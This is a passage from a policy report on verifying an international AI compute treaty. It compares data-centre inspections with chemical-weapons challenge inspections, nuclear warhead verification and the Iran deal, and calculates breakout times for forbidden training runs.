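Suppose the computers compare 10,000 results a year, and the treaty allows ten unexplained faults. The number of ways to choose ten failures out of 10,000 is

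C(10,000, 10) ≈ 2.7×10^33.

The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 111, so ten well-placed faults could carry 111 bits. By the same calculation, 26 faults could carry a 256-bit encryption key. They could not carry a model, because even a small one contains billions of bits. The danger is therefore to short secrets, such as keys or the answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question. Cankaya warns that leaks of fewer than ten bits could matter.

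The parties could reduce the leak by withholding the order of the results. If the verifier learned only the year-end total of faults, between zero and ten, it would learn less than four bits. But then it couldn't respond to a particular failure until the year was over. As a compromise, the parties could report totals for small groups of results and investigate a group only if it had too many faults.

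Another possibility is to release a result when two of three computers agree. A single rigged computer could not then block a result, but two working together could release a false verdict or a secret. Cankaya's requirement that all the computers agree protects the prover better against that, but it blocks more results. Which rule is better depends on how much the prover trusts the third party.

Honest answers can also reveal a secret if the verifier asks enough questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can narrow about 1,000 possibilities to one, so a verifier that could repeatedly ask whether a model was larger than some chosen size would soon know the size. Each answer in Agentic Witnessing is one of four options and carries at most two bits, so 50 questions could reveal up to 100 bits. The treaty should therefore limit the number of questions as well as faults, and fix the wording of the questions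 in advance.

Some cryptographic proofs have the same weakness. Sable's proofs leak some information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. One GPU could produce that many in three weeks. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment to a model covers only about 16 million requests, after which the provider must spend another 39 minutes making a new one.

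### Nuclear warheads as a precedent

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem. A state that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads must show that they are genuine, but the radiation measurements that would prove this can also reveal how to build one. One solution is an information barrier, a device that analyses the measurements internally and displays only a simple result. Cankaya describes two such devices. CIVET used simple hardware and jointly developed software to produce a "go" or "no-go" answer. TRIS used custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum in isolation.

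Both sides must trust the barrier, though either might have rigged it. The inspectors cannot take it home after a measurement, because it may still contain secrets. Joint random selection can help. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, one of them rigged. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take five of the others apart. The rigged device has a 10 per cent chance of being the one in use and a 50 per cent chance of being among those the inspectors open. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors are certain to open a rigged one, although they must still recognise the alteration. AI investigators could select network taps and optical parts in the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest, following IAEA practice, that data centre owners could inspect a random sample of the verifier's measuring devices.

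In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which detectors never record the secret. The inspectors compare a warhead with a template, another warhead already accepted as genuine. They send neutrons through each, and detectors on the far side count the neutrons that pass through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with the number of counts that should bring its total to an agreed value.

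Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and 300 neutrons should reach one detector. The host preloads that detector with about 700 counts. If 600 neutrons should reach another detector, the host preloads it with about 400. If the warhead matches the template, every detector ends up near 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, compares this to placing a photograph over its own negative, which leaves a uniform grey.

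The preloaded numbers must vary at random. If the detector were preloaded with exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 neutrons would vary, typically by about √300, or 17, and the inspectors could estimate the secret number from the size of the variation. If the preload instead follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 700, the total varies by about √1,000, or 32, at every position, so the inspectors learn nothing about the secret number from the variation.

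A cheating host might bring a fake warhead with preloads that match it. To guard against this, the inspectors decide at random which set of preloaded detectors to use with the template and which with the warhead. A host that prepared a different set for each object would have a 50 per cent chance of passing one test and about a 3 per cent chance of passing five independent tests.

The protocol protects the secret only if the objects match. If 450 neutrons reach the first detector instead of 300, its total will be about 1,150, and the inspectors will see how the two objects differ at that point. This can happen to an honest host if workers place a genuine warhead slightly to one side. The detectors near its edges will then show too many or too few counts, and the pattern may reveal its outline.

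Researchers have tested such methods on substitutes for warheads. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a system that uses detectors without electronics, in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into bubbles. The system could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that compares the isotopes in two objects. The method distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from fakes with high confidence. These laboratory results are encouraging, but the researchers controlled both the objects and the equipment, and no hostile government was trying to deceive them.

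The MIT paper also points out that a fake will pass such a comparison if the template is an identical fake. Treaty investigators face the same problem when they compare a suspect chip with reference samples. They could at least hide the manufacturer's design by comparing the photographs inside an information barrier that reported only whether the circuits matched. But ordinary manufacturing differences or a badly aligned photograph could cause a mismatch, and the investigators would then want to see the part of the design that didn't match.

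Hosts can reduce the risk of an honest error by rehearsing the test in private. Similarly, a data centre operator could rerun a disputed record on its own computer before the formal check and correct a wrong batch size or software version without disclosing anything. A guilty operator would learn that it was about to fail, but it could not replace the record because it had already committed to the contents. It could still use the warning to destroy other evidence, so the order to preserve records should take effect before the rehearsal begins.

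## Challenge inspections and managed access in a data centre

Some disputes need a site visit, because hashes and replayed records can't show whether a hall contains undeclared chips or whether a hidden cable bypasses the network taps. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for visiting a suspected site at short notice. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

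### From the request to the report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not. The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. The Council can stop the inspection within the first 12 hours by a three-quarters majority, which is 31 votes. If both parties to the dispute sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can prevent that majority by withholding their votes.

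The request must describe the suspected breach and the size and type of the site, but the accuser can withhold the location until shortly before the inspectors travel. An accused state that sits on the Council may therefore learn that it is under suspicion before it knows which site to prepare.

The timetable comes from *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex. It starts when the team arrives at the point of entry, usually an airport.

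| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | Talks at the point of entry about the site's perimeter end |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter and starts its own monitoring of the exits |
| 108 hours | The host gives access to the site |
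| 192 hours | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Much of the delay comes from negotiating the perimeter. If the host rejects the accuser's perimeter, it can propose a wider one. The two sides can negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site, and if they still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final. Those 72 hours and the 36 hours allowed for the journey add up to the 108-hour limit. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how 28 experts applied these rules to a hypothetical case. They saw that a host might want a wider perimeter to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building, or to gain more places to hide things.

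The inspection itself may last 84 hours. According to the definitions in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, this period starts when the team gets access to the site, not when it lands, and excludes time spent on briefings. With the minimum notice, the longest lawful interval from notice to the end of the inspection is therefore

12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours,

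or eight and a half days, plus any briefings held after access begins. In that time, the example site could perform about 2.9×10^24 operations. Earlier notice or an agreed extension would add to the total.

The rules set shorter deadlines for most sites that a state has already declared. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and give access within another three, which cuts the total to 123 hours. An AI treaty could shorten this further for declared data centres, because the parties could agree on each perimeter when they registered the site.

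The team must write a preliminary report within 72 hours of its return. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days and must describe both what the inspectors found and how much access the accused state gave them.

### Hiding secrets without hiding the evidence

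Managed access is the Convention's name for the rules that let a host protect unrelated secrets during an inspection. Paragraph 48 of Part X lists seven measures as examples. The negotiators had chemical plants in mind, where the evidence is in tanks, pipes and soil, and computers mostly hold commercial secrets. In a data centre, inspectors come to examine the computers themselves.

The first measure is removing sensitive papers from offices. A data centre could safely remove design notes for its models, but the host should have to keep delivery notes, wiring plans and maintenance logs available, because they might show that undeclared chips had arrived. Inspectors could read these records in a supervised room and leave without copies.

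Paragraph 48 also lets the host shroud sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers. A cover over a rack would hide the number of chips and the cables connecting them. A better cover would have openings for serial numbers, seals and network ports. The Convention already allows something similar, since a host can satisfy inspectors by lifting part of a shroud.

Of the managed-access measures, logging off computers would do the most damage to evidence, because ending a job can erase the only copy of a forbidden program. The order to preserve records and memory should therefore take effect before the host logs anything off. The host could still cover every screen or switch it off, since neither destroys evidence.

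Another measure limits the analysis of chemical samples to checking whether a listed chemical is present. Tucker describes software with five levels of "blinding", the strictest of which reports only yes or no. The chemist then can't tell whether the match was exact, or even whether the machine was working. A one-word verdict from an evaluation environment has the same weakness, although running the same check on a second computer provides some protection. The blinding software also ignores chemicals not on the treaty's lists. Software that screens workloads could likewise miss a training method its designers had not foreseen.

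The experts preferred to let the host watch a full analysis. This might protect a model's weights, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but it would not protect the architecture, which a skilled inspector could remember and write down after leaving the site.

Under random selective access, inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms and see only those. In Tucker's hypothetical case, the host opened five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If one room had contained something forbidden, the inspectors would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing it. Some of the experts thought the method was unsuitable for the laboratory, because it works best when the spaces look alike and have the same purpose, as storage bunkers do.

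For random inspection, servers in a data centre are much more like bunkers than like laboratories. The example site has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, with eight chips in each. Opening 60 servers at random would expose very little of the site's equipment, but if 63 had been tampered with, the inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. If only one had been tampered with, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

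Unlike a bunker's contents, a computing job can be moved between servers by software in minutes. Random selection therefore works better for checking physical facts, such as whether a server contains extra chips, than for checking what it is running. To check the jobs, inspectors should choose from records whose hashes the verifier already holds.

In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. At a chemical plant, one inspector might walk through a pilot plant while the rest of the team waits at the door. A lone inspector could count racks in a military data hall, but could not check a chip's identity without equipment. The host might still fear a hidden camera, and the accuser might doubt a single witness. Two inspectors from different countries, using instruments the host had already examined, would be more convincing.

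### When the host refuses access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of resolving the suspicion (paragraph 42). It must also try to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected breach. The Convention lets a host protect its national security, but not use that right to conceal a violation.

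Suppose the army refuses to open a hall that the accuser believes contains 2,000 undeclared chips. The host could reasonably start by offering to meter the hall's electricity supply. That many H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts at full load, so a reading of 50 kilowatts over several days would show that they weren't all in use, though not that the hall was empty. The host could then let one inspector look in from the doorway, or disconnect the hall's network cables and have both sides seal the ends. If the question concerned a particular job, the host could offer its records to the evaluation environment instead.

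This duty is weak because the host and the inspectors may disagree about whether an offer is "reasonable", and the visit ends after 84 hours even if they still disagree. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by listing acceptable alternatives in advance for each kind of refusal. For example, a host that closed a hall would have to provide a meter reading and a doorway inspection, and failing to provide them would be a separate breach.

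Domestic law can also delay access. Tucker explains that if the owner of a private site in the United States refuses entry, the government must obtain a criminal warrant, with a separate one for each owner who refuses. One company may own a data centre's building, another the servers and a third the model running on them. The American law that implements the Convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A treaty that promises access within 24 hours, as the MIRI draft does, would need domestic laws that allow it.

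### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors would find it easiest to answer questions about the hardware:

| Question | Evidence at the site | What could mislead inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | A physical count, with each chip signing a message to confirm its serial number | Chips moved out before the visit |
| Could they train a large model together? | Network switches and cables between servers | Legal training needs the same equipment |
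| Does any link bypass the taps? | Cables traced to every point where they leave the building | A link connected only between visits |
| Has anyone opened a monitor? | Seals and tamper-evident casings | A skilfully copied seal |
| Have the chips been busy? | Electricity and cooling records | Legal work uses similar amounts of power |
| What did they compute? | Stored records that match earlier hashes | Work that never crossed a tap |

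An inspection would be most conclusive at a site the state had never declared. If the treaty required states to declare every large group of chips, finding 10,000 in an undeclared warehouse would establish a breach, whatever they had been computing. At a declared site, the chips are supposed to be there, so finding them would not settle a dispute about what they had computed.

A finished computation leaves almost nothing physical behind. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that served customers, and once the operator has overwritten its memory, even an electron microscope would show only the circuits. Inspectors couldn't tell from the hardware whether another copy of the model existed elsewhere. They would need records and interviews to establish a job's purpose and who ordered it.

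Chemical inspectors do somewhat better because production leaves residues. Even so, the experts at Tucker's workshop doubted that a team would find a "smoking gun" such as filled shells. A guilty state would probably refuse entry to a building that contained any, since refusal would harm it less than proof of a violation. The experts expected inspectors to find, at most, a pattern of discrepancies. In a data centre, such a pattern might combine high electricity bills, empty racks and staff who couldn't explain their overtime.

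The time limit would also restrict the search. In Tucker's scenario, a team of 30 each inspect for eight hours in every 24, which gives 840 inspector-hours over 84 hours. If two inspectors needed half an hour to examine each server, all 1,250 servers would take 1,250 inspector-hours, even if nobody had to guard the gates. The team would therefore have to select servers at random even if the host had no secrets.

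The team would also need unusual skills. In 2002, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, and its inspectors could examine hard disks only as far as their own knowledge allowed. An AI inspectorate would have to make such experts the core of its staff and compete for them with the companies it inspected. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

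### What could leave before the inspectors arrive

Exit monitoring is meant to stop a host from removing evidence while inspectors wait at the gate. The team photographs and logs the vehicles that leave and may inspect them under managed access. Part X exempts personal cars and people leaving on foot. In one trial at a chemical plant, the shifts changed during the inspection and dozens of vehicles left together. The inspectors couldn't check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums.

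This system would work fairly well for servers. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the example site's 1,250 would weigh over 160 tonnes. Moving them would take several lorries and leave behind empty racks and unused cooling pipes. But up to 24 hours can pass between the OPCW's notice and the host's first vehicle log, and another 24 before the inspectors start their own. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered the host's log "utterly lacking in credibility". Individual chips could also be removed from their servers and driven out in a car.

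Someone could remove a model's weights from a data centre without a vehicle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transmit in under three minutes. An employee could also carry them out on a drive in a pocket.

A data centre therefore needs exit monitoring on its network before the notice arrives, which network taps already in place would provide. The treaty could also cap the site's outgoing traffic from the moment of notice. At 10 megabits per second, less than half of the two-terabyte model could leave in 204 hours. A cap that low would cut off most customers of a busy site, which is another reason to shorten the timetable. Neither measure would help if the model had left months earlier or if the site had no taps.

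### Lessons from trial inspections

States held trial inspections before they had agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists papers on a trial challenge inspection in Spain and on trial inspections in Switzerland and Australia. According to Tucker, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had conducted trial challenge inspections by 2002.

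Britain held its trials at government sites to learn how to protect military secrets. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told the workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access, provided the host prepared carefully. This is the most encouraging result for AI, because governments are likely to claim that their military data centres are too sensitive for any access. But the British hosts were not hiding a violation, and a host that was hiding one would also want time to prepare.

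In the British trials, inspectors suspected they were being steered when hosts seemed too helpful. Walker advised hosts who did not know an answer to find it, since a wrong guess could look like a lie. Engineers explaining a failed chip would face the same risk.

Other exercises exposed practical problems. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75 per cent of what they heard. Briefings at American military sites were among the worst, because the hosts tried to reveal as little as possible. Most importantly, the trials used teams of only about ten, but a large military or industrial site could need many more inspectors.

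No one appears to have run an equivalent trial in a large AI data centre. One would be fairly cheap to organise, and allies could run the first. The host could secretly add a few undeclared servers or an unmonitored cable, so the organisers could measure how often the inspectors found them.

### Why no state has requested one

By July 2025, more than 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, and nobody had used the separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

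Before the 2002 workshop, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of a breach at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Tucker explains that a request could expose intelligence sources and provoke a retaliatory request. An inspection that found nothing might also embarrass the accuser and make a guilty state look innocent.

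Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states are unwilling to use the procedure when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. The two leading AI powers would not need a protector, because if either accused the other, it would have to expect inspectors at its own data centres soon afterwards.

States have also found less confrontational procedures than challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain under other arrangements, some of them improvised. A government can invite experts to examine an attack on its own territory without demanding access to another state's. This would be of little use against a secret training run, because only the suspected state could invite the inspectors.

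Challenge inspections may go unused because the threat of one deters violations, but the recent record makes it hard to believe that this is the full explanation. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the OPCW's Director-General expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks. He also reminded the members that his staff "cannot initiate any investigation" under the Convention, so inspectors can go only if a government asks.

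Years without a challenge inspection have let routine preparations slip. By 31 May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, 20 had not given complete information about visas, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond quickly. An AI treaty could require these arrangements to be in place before it took effect and to be tested in an exercise every year.

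### On-site inspections under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a slower procedure and requires a vote to approve an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to vote in favour within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members could block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection proceeds unless 31 members vote to stop it. The test-ban rule better protects an accused state from harassment, but a state with many allies on the council could use it to avoid scrutiny.

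The inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. They could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, since seismic readings may not locate an explosion precisely. The search could last 60 days, and the Council could extend it by another 70. The host could close off small sites within the area, up to 50 square kilometres in total, as long as it tried to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means.

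This long timetable suits the evidence, because an underground explosion leaves a cavity, causes small aftershocks and produces radioactive gases that can take weeks to seep to the surface. One of them, argon-37, has a half-life of about 35 days. The treaty is not in force, so inspectors have only rehearsed. In 2014, they spent five weeks in Jordan looking for signs of a simulated test.

Evidence in a data centre disappears much faster, so inspectors have to get in quickly. Once they have sealed the storage drives and secured copies of the working memory, the rest can take longer. An AI treaty could give a small team access within 24 hours, mainly to preserve evidence, and then allow several weeks for examination in the evaluation environment while the host keeps using its other machines. The chemical treaty's 84-hour limit would be too short for this second stage, since tracing a single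 corrupted server has taken engineers days even with the operator's full cooperation.

### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, propose that anomalies in computing should trigger inspections automatically, because governments have failed to request them. They argue that verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, semiconductor exports and cloud computing, as well as voluntary reports from operators. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a government's request.

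The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In the bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral agreements used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, and institutions were eight to nine times as likely as individual states to use remote monitoring. These figures show what governments have accepted, but they don't measure which arrangement catches more violations. They suggest that a treaty between only the United States and China would depart from precedent if it relied on a neutral inspectorate.

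An automatic trigger would spare states the political risk of accusing one another, and the host could admit inspectors without appearing to have lost an argument. But false alarms would also trigger inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and they leave how to calibrate the trigger to later work.

In the earlier example of monthly tests at 100 sites, a 1 per cent false-alarm probability would cause about 12 inspections of compliant sites a year. If one site in 1,000 was in violation in any month, only about one inspection a year would be of a guilty site. Each mistaken inspection would expose some of a compliant state's secrets, and after a few years the state might reasonably ask to leave the treaty.

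Requiring two independent kinds of alarm would cut mistaken inspections to about one every eight years, while still detecting 81 per cent of violations. The lower steps of the escalation ladder would remove more false alarms.

Common-mode faults would still get through some of these filters. If one defective update triggered inspections at all 100 sites, sending a team of 30 to each would require 3,000 inspectors, about 30 times as many as the OPCW has. Inspectors should visit a few of the sites, chosen at random. Random choice would also keep a host from staging a harmless failure at one site to draw inspectors away from another.

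A hostile verifier could abuse the trigger by sabotaging a monitor to get inspectors into a particular building. It would gain less if the inspectors came from third countries or if its own observer had to stay outside. A voting rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's could also be used to stop the inspection if the alarm was obviously false. With these safeguards, the trigger would start an inspection without waiting for an accusation, whereas governments have been reluctant to start inspections since 1997.

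## Investigation time against breakout time

An inspection that starts automatically saves the days governments would otherwise spend deciding whether to accuse each other. How much those days matter depends on what arms control experts call the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs, from the first detectable breach, to obtain what the treaty forbids. Under an AI treaty, the forbidden item would usually be a trained model.

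### How long a forbidden training run takes

If a training run needs W operations, and N chips each perform r useful operations per second, the breakout time is

T = W / (N × r).

The example site has 10,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations per second. It would take 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the limit for a training run in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft also sets a limit of 10^23 for further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. The highest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is 10^27.

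| Target | Operations | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit for further training | 10^23 | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| MIRI's limit for a training run | 10^24 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate, rounded) | 2×10^25 | 58 days | 5.8 days |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5×10^26 | 4 years | 145 days |
| Highest proposed limit | 10^27 | 8 years | 289 days |

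A violator's chips could be about 2.5 times as fast as in the table if, as MIRI assumes, they train with less precise, 8-bit numbers and reach half their peak speed. The example site would then pass 10^24 operations in 28 hours.

A violator can exceed a limit without obtaining anything dangerous. MIRI set its limit slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. A violator that stopped just above 10^24 would have broken the treaty but gained little. The longer times in the table are therefore a better guide to how long the other states have to prevent harm, although nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

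Developers rarely plan very long runs, because a competitor who starts later with better chips can overtake them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the longest sensible run at about 4.5 months. This assumes that chips deliver 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, that algorithms become three times as efficient, and that spending on the largest runs grows 3.5 times. The limit is one divided by the sum of the continuous growth rates:

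1 / (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) = 0.375 years.

If a treaty stopped the growth in efficiency and spending, but chips kept improving at the same rate, the limit would rise to about 3.2 years. A violator would then have a reason to run a small, inconspicuous cluster for a long time. A hundred chips would reach 10^24 operations in 290 days. Investigators would have more time to catch such a run, but fewer signs of it to notice.

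### Whether an investigation can finish in time

The treaty's procedure can prevent a violator from succeeding only if

detection time + investigation time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose the example site secretly starts a run of 2×10^25 operations, and its flags trigger an alarm after two weeks. The escalation ladder takes up to 17 days to reach an inspection. The inspection lasts 84 hours, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the treaty body takes its full 14 days to reach a finding. That makes 48.5 days, which leaves just over nine for a response. Cutting off the site's electricity would be quick enough, but economic sanctions would not. With 100,000 chips, the run would finish before the alarm.

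A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can last eight and a half days from notice to finish. That is much shorter than the 58 days the example site would need to train a model like GPT-4, but longer than the 5.8 days that 100,000 chips would need. The example site could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in less than the five days the draft gives a government to provide its first explanation. MIRI's researchers chose short deadlines because they hoped states would wait for a ruling before resorting to sabotage or force.

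The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed 24 days for a dispute over access to an undeclared site. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work there, it first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification, a stage with no deadline. The 24 days began only when it asked for access:

- For the first 14 days, Iran and the IAEA could try to agree on a visit or another way to resolve the concern.
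- If they failed, the deal's Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do. Iran was one of its eight members, and five votes were enough. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China.
- Iran then had three days to carry out the decision.

If Iran still refused, the deal allowed up to 35 more days of consultation. A complaint to the UN Security Council would bring back the old UN sanctions after another 30 days, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The process could take 89 days from the request for access. The example site could perform about 8.3×10^24 operations in 24 days and 3.1×10^25 in 89, so it could finish training a model like GPT-4 before the sanctions returned.

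American critics of the deal argued that 24 days was enough time to clear out a small workshop. Supporters replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. Later events supported the second argument, at least for sites that had contained nuclear material. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in Iran, and Iran did not agree until late August, seven months later, despite the 24-day procedure. Inspectors still found uranium particles at both sites, although the suspected activities dated from the early 2000s. A finished computation leaves no such residue in a data centre, so the evidence could be lost during a similar delay unless the prover had already committed to its records.

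### Making breakout slower

The Iran deal also gave inspectors more time by slowing breakout. It limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. A 24-day dispute would take up less than 7 per cent of that year.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, proposes the same approach for AI. It recommends a breakout time of two to three years, because AI progress is hard to predict and an estimated three years might turn out to be only one year. The treaty's limits on models and chips would become stricter if better algorithms leaked or someone released a powerful model.

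Rearranging the breakout formula gives the number of chips that a violator could have for a breakout time of T:

N = W / (r × T).

For a breakout time of one year, a state could have only 79 connected chips if the forbidden run needed 10^24 operations, about 1,600 if it needed 2×10^25, and about 40,000 if it needed 5×10^26. A state with a million chips would have to give up most of them or keep them in small groups that could not train a model together.

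MIRI's researchers considered the objection that their draft treaty makes breakout time too short by letting states keep their chips. They accept that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to let states keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models, and they rely on verification and enforcement to stop a violator in time. The draft would let the treaty's Executive Council limit chip production, which would at least keep breakout time from getting much shorter.

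### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections on a similar calculation. Its safeguards glossary defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency then sets a target, called the timeliness goal, for how soon inspectors should detect that a state has diverted the material. This goal is meant to be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time.

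| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals do not guarantee a warning in time. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the bomb parts ready about three weeks before the next one. The glossary's conversion times assume that the state has already built the other parts of the weapon and the necessary facilities.

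An AI treaty could set its goal for detection time by subtracting the time needed for investigation and response from the breakout time. For the run of 2×10^25 operations at the example site, the investigation takes 34.5 days. If shutting down the site takes one more day, the verifier has about 22 days to detect the run. For 100,000 chips, investigation and response would take longer than breakout, so no inspection schedule would be frequent enough. The parties would have to shorten the investigation or restrict the site before the investigation ended.

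The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a state enrich the other half, but the LessWrong essay points out that AI models can help their developers build the next model. A state also can't use 80 per cent of a bomb, but a training run that stops at 80 per cent may leave a useful model. Most importantly, inspectors can weigh seized plutonium to check that they have it all, but they can't tell from a seized copy of a model how many others exist.

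### What shortens breakout

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations a violator needs. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates this progress by finding newer models that match an older model's capabilities with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the efficiency gain at roughly two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about six times. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the widest range of estimates, from three to 60 times a year.

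The table shows how long the example site would need to match a model that now takes 2×10^25 operations:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 58 days | 29 days | 14 days |
| 3 times | 58 days | 19 days | 6.4 days |
| 6 times | 58 days | 9.6 days | 1.6 days |
| 60 times | 58 days | 23 hours | 23 minutes |

If the breakout time shrank by a factor of three each year, it would fall below the eight and a half days of a chemical weapons inspection after about 21 months, or after 13 months if it shrank by a factor of six each year. A treaty that fixed its deadlines in days would need to review them at least annually.

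These estimates describe years of unrestricted research and rapidly growing training runs, so progress under a treaty might be slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain depends on scale. It attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (measured on a logarithmic scale) to a new type of model, the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both innovations help large runs more than small ones. If that is right, a violator with a small cluster would benefit less than the annual rates suggest. But a single discovery can cause a sudden jump. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

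Starting from an existing model shortens breakout further, since the violator has already done most of the training or can download the result. According to MIRI, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and many had published the weights. The example site could exceed the draft's limit on further training in seven hours. A violator could also use distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. The LessWrong essay therefore proposes destroying the weights of the most powerful models, including GPT-6, so that everyone would have to start from weaker ones. That would not affect models whose weights are already public.

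If the 58-day run began 40 days before the first flag, investigators would have only 18 days left. They could estimate how much of the run might already be done, in the worst case, with what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and any unexplained chip-hours could have gone into a forbidden run.

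A run of 2×10^25 operations needs about 13.9 million chip-hours, and the example site has 240,000 a day. Suppose that, when the flag arrives, the operator can't account for 4.8 million chip-hours from the past month. If all of them went into a prohibited run, 9.1 million would remain, and the site could finish in about 38 days. Investigators can safely take longer if the operator then explains most of the missing hours. But the accounts must be very complete to rule out a small violation, because a run of 10^24 operations needs about 694,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the site's annual total.

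### Stopping the clock with a freeze

If the treaty body can freeze a site while a case is open, the investigation no longer has to finish before the training run does. The condition becomes

detection time + time to impose the freeze < breakout time.

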